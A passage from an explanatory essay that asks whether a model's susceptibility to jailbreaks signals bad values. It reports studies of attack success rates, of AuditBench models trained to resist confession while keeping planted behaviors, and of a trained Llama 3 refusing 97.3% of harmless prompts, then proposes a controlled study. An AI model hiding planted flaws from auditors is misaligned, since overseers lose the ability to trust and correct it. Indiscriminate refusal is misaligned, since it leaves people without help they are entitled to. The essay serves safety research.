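The same post gives slight evidence of a link between this misbehavior and susceptibility to jailbreaks, since Anthropic found the misbehavior and increased susceptibility when it assessed its Claude 4 models. But the company mostly attributes the misbehavior to gaps in safety training, which included almost no examples of models using tools. Gaps in training could also explain the jailbreaks, in which case both problems would have a common cause.

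Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did measure how often attacks succeeded, in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They trained models to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with statements expressing malice and other bad traits. None of the 66 statements mentioned specific harms. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 27% to zero for an automated search for attack strings, and from 26% to 6% for an attack in which another model develops the prompts. The training helped Llama 2 much less.

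This could be because a better character makes a model more resistant, but there are two other possible explanations. The method disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to give the right answer anyway, which could make it more resistant regardless of the statements' content. The trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so some of its resistance may be indiscriminate refusal.

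To separate the effect of the traits from that of the training method, Le and colleagues trained another copy in the same way to endorse the bad traits and reject the good ones. The attack that used another model succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% before the training, but the automated search succeeded 20% of the time, down from 27%. The traits clearly matter, since training the model to endorse the good ones gave much better results. But the method itself also seems to provide some protection, at least against the automated search.

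### Hardening a model against attack

The opposite experiment is to make a model harder to attack and check whether it misbehaves less when nobody is attacking it. *AuditBench* includes a version of this. After planting the behaviors, the researchers trained the models to resist prompts designed to extract a confession. The models then confessed much less often but kept their planted behaviors, so the training had only hidden the flaw.

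Training against harmful requests may do somewhat more. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov and colleagues' work, reports that a scaled-down version of the company's alignment training only slightly reduced misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas. In another experiment, researchers trained a model mostly on conversations containing harmful requests or jailbreak attempts. Its behavior in the dilemmas improved faster when they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of the conversations, without changing the users' requests. So the variety of the training mattered, as well as practice at refusing.

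### Attacking a rule with no moral content

Even a careful experiment might produce a model that is simply bad at following rules under pressure. Medical researchers use "negative controls" to detect such hidden explanations. For example, people who take vitamins might have fewer heart attacks. If they also have fewer car accidents, which vitamins can't prevent, they are probably more cautious in general, and that could explain the difference in heart attacks too.

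For a language model, the control could be a rule such as "answer in valid JSON", a standard data format, or "include the word 'kiwi'". Researchers would attack this rule with the same effort as a rule against helping poisoners. If both break equally easily, the weakness is general, as it was in the models that learned never to write "purple". Here is an invented example with two groups of models:

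| | Attacks succeed against the moral rule | Attacks succeed against the neutral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models with worse values | 50% | 45% |
| Models with better values | 30% | 28% |
| Difference | 20 points | 17 points |

Only three of the 20 points are specific to the moral rule. Without the control, we might have attributed all 20 to the models' values.

The control works only if any hidden factor that distorts the main comparison also affects the control, as *Negative controls and how to use them* explains. Some evidence suggests that moral and neutral rules share a weakness. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. Most of the instructions were neutral, though a few concerned matters such as swearing and personal data. When the researchers then gave the model written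 safety rules, its rate of unsafe behavior on a separate test was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% before the training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that similar training with no safety examples also reduced successful jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The control can still mislead. Developers train models far more heavily to refuse dangerous requests than to write "kiwi", so a moral rule might hold up better because of that extra training. A model with bad values might also disregard all rules, and subtracting the neutral result would then hide a real effect of its values. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that opposite biases can cancel out, so a reassuring result doesn't prove that a comparison is sound.

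### A proposed study

A convincing study would combine these designs. The one outlined here is a proposal, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Researchers would choose eight open base models from different developers and make 12 copies of each, for a total of 96. This is practical, at least with small models, since Chang and colleagues trained even more. The copies would form four groups:

| | Ordinary refusal training | The same training plus hardening against attacks |
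|---|---|---|
| Documents describing good values | 24 copies | 24 copies |
| Documents describing bad values | 24 copies | 24 copies |

The researchers would instill the values with Li and colleagues' method. The bad-values documents would describe an assistant that pursues its tasks without caring who gets hurt, and they wouldn't mention refusals or jailbreaks. The researchers would also train every copy to follow a neutral rule, using as many examples as they used to train it to refuse harmful requests.

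Before attacking any of the copies, the researchers would check that the bad-values copies misbehave more in unfamiliar situations. They would also check that both groups are equally capable, refuse plain harmful requests equally often and follow the neutral rule equally well. If the bad-values copies already complied with plain harmful requests, those requests would be enough to reveal the problem without a jailbreak.

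The researchers would then measure:

- how often attacks succeed against the moral and neutral rules with 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using new attacks built for each copy and no outside filters
- how often each copy misbehaves when nobody is attacking it
- how often it refuses harmless requests.

The judges wouldn't know which group a copy belonged to. The researchers would report each kind of attack separately, since some kinds reveal more about values than others.

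They would also decide in advance what counts as "easy to attack", such as complying with more than half of the harmful requests within ten attempts. If 15 of the 24 unhardened bad-values copies and 5 of the 24 good-values copies met this standard, the likelihood ratio would be 3. Finding that a model was easy to attack would then raise the estimated probability that it is misaligned from 20% to 43%. If the counts were 12 and 10, the ratio would be 1.2, and the probability would rise only to 23%.

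Copies of the same base model resemble one another, so the result should also hold across base models. If values made no difference, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that the bad-values copies would be easier to attack for at least seven of the eight base models.

| Result | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| Bad-values copies are easier to attack on the moral rule but not on the neutral one | Supports it |
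| They are easier to attack on both rules by similar amounts | Counts against it, unless bad values make models ignore all rules |
| The two groups are equally easy to attack | Counts against it |
| The groups differ only under some attacks | Supports it for those attacks |
| Hardening stops attacks but leaves misbehavior unchanged | Resistance in a hardened model is little evidence of good values |

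Even a clear result would apply only to values researchers had deliberately instilled. To find out whether it also holds for models trained in the usual way, a developer could run the same attack and behavior tests on every version of a model it trains, including those it doesn't release. Outsiders can't do this because they see only the versions the developer releases.
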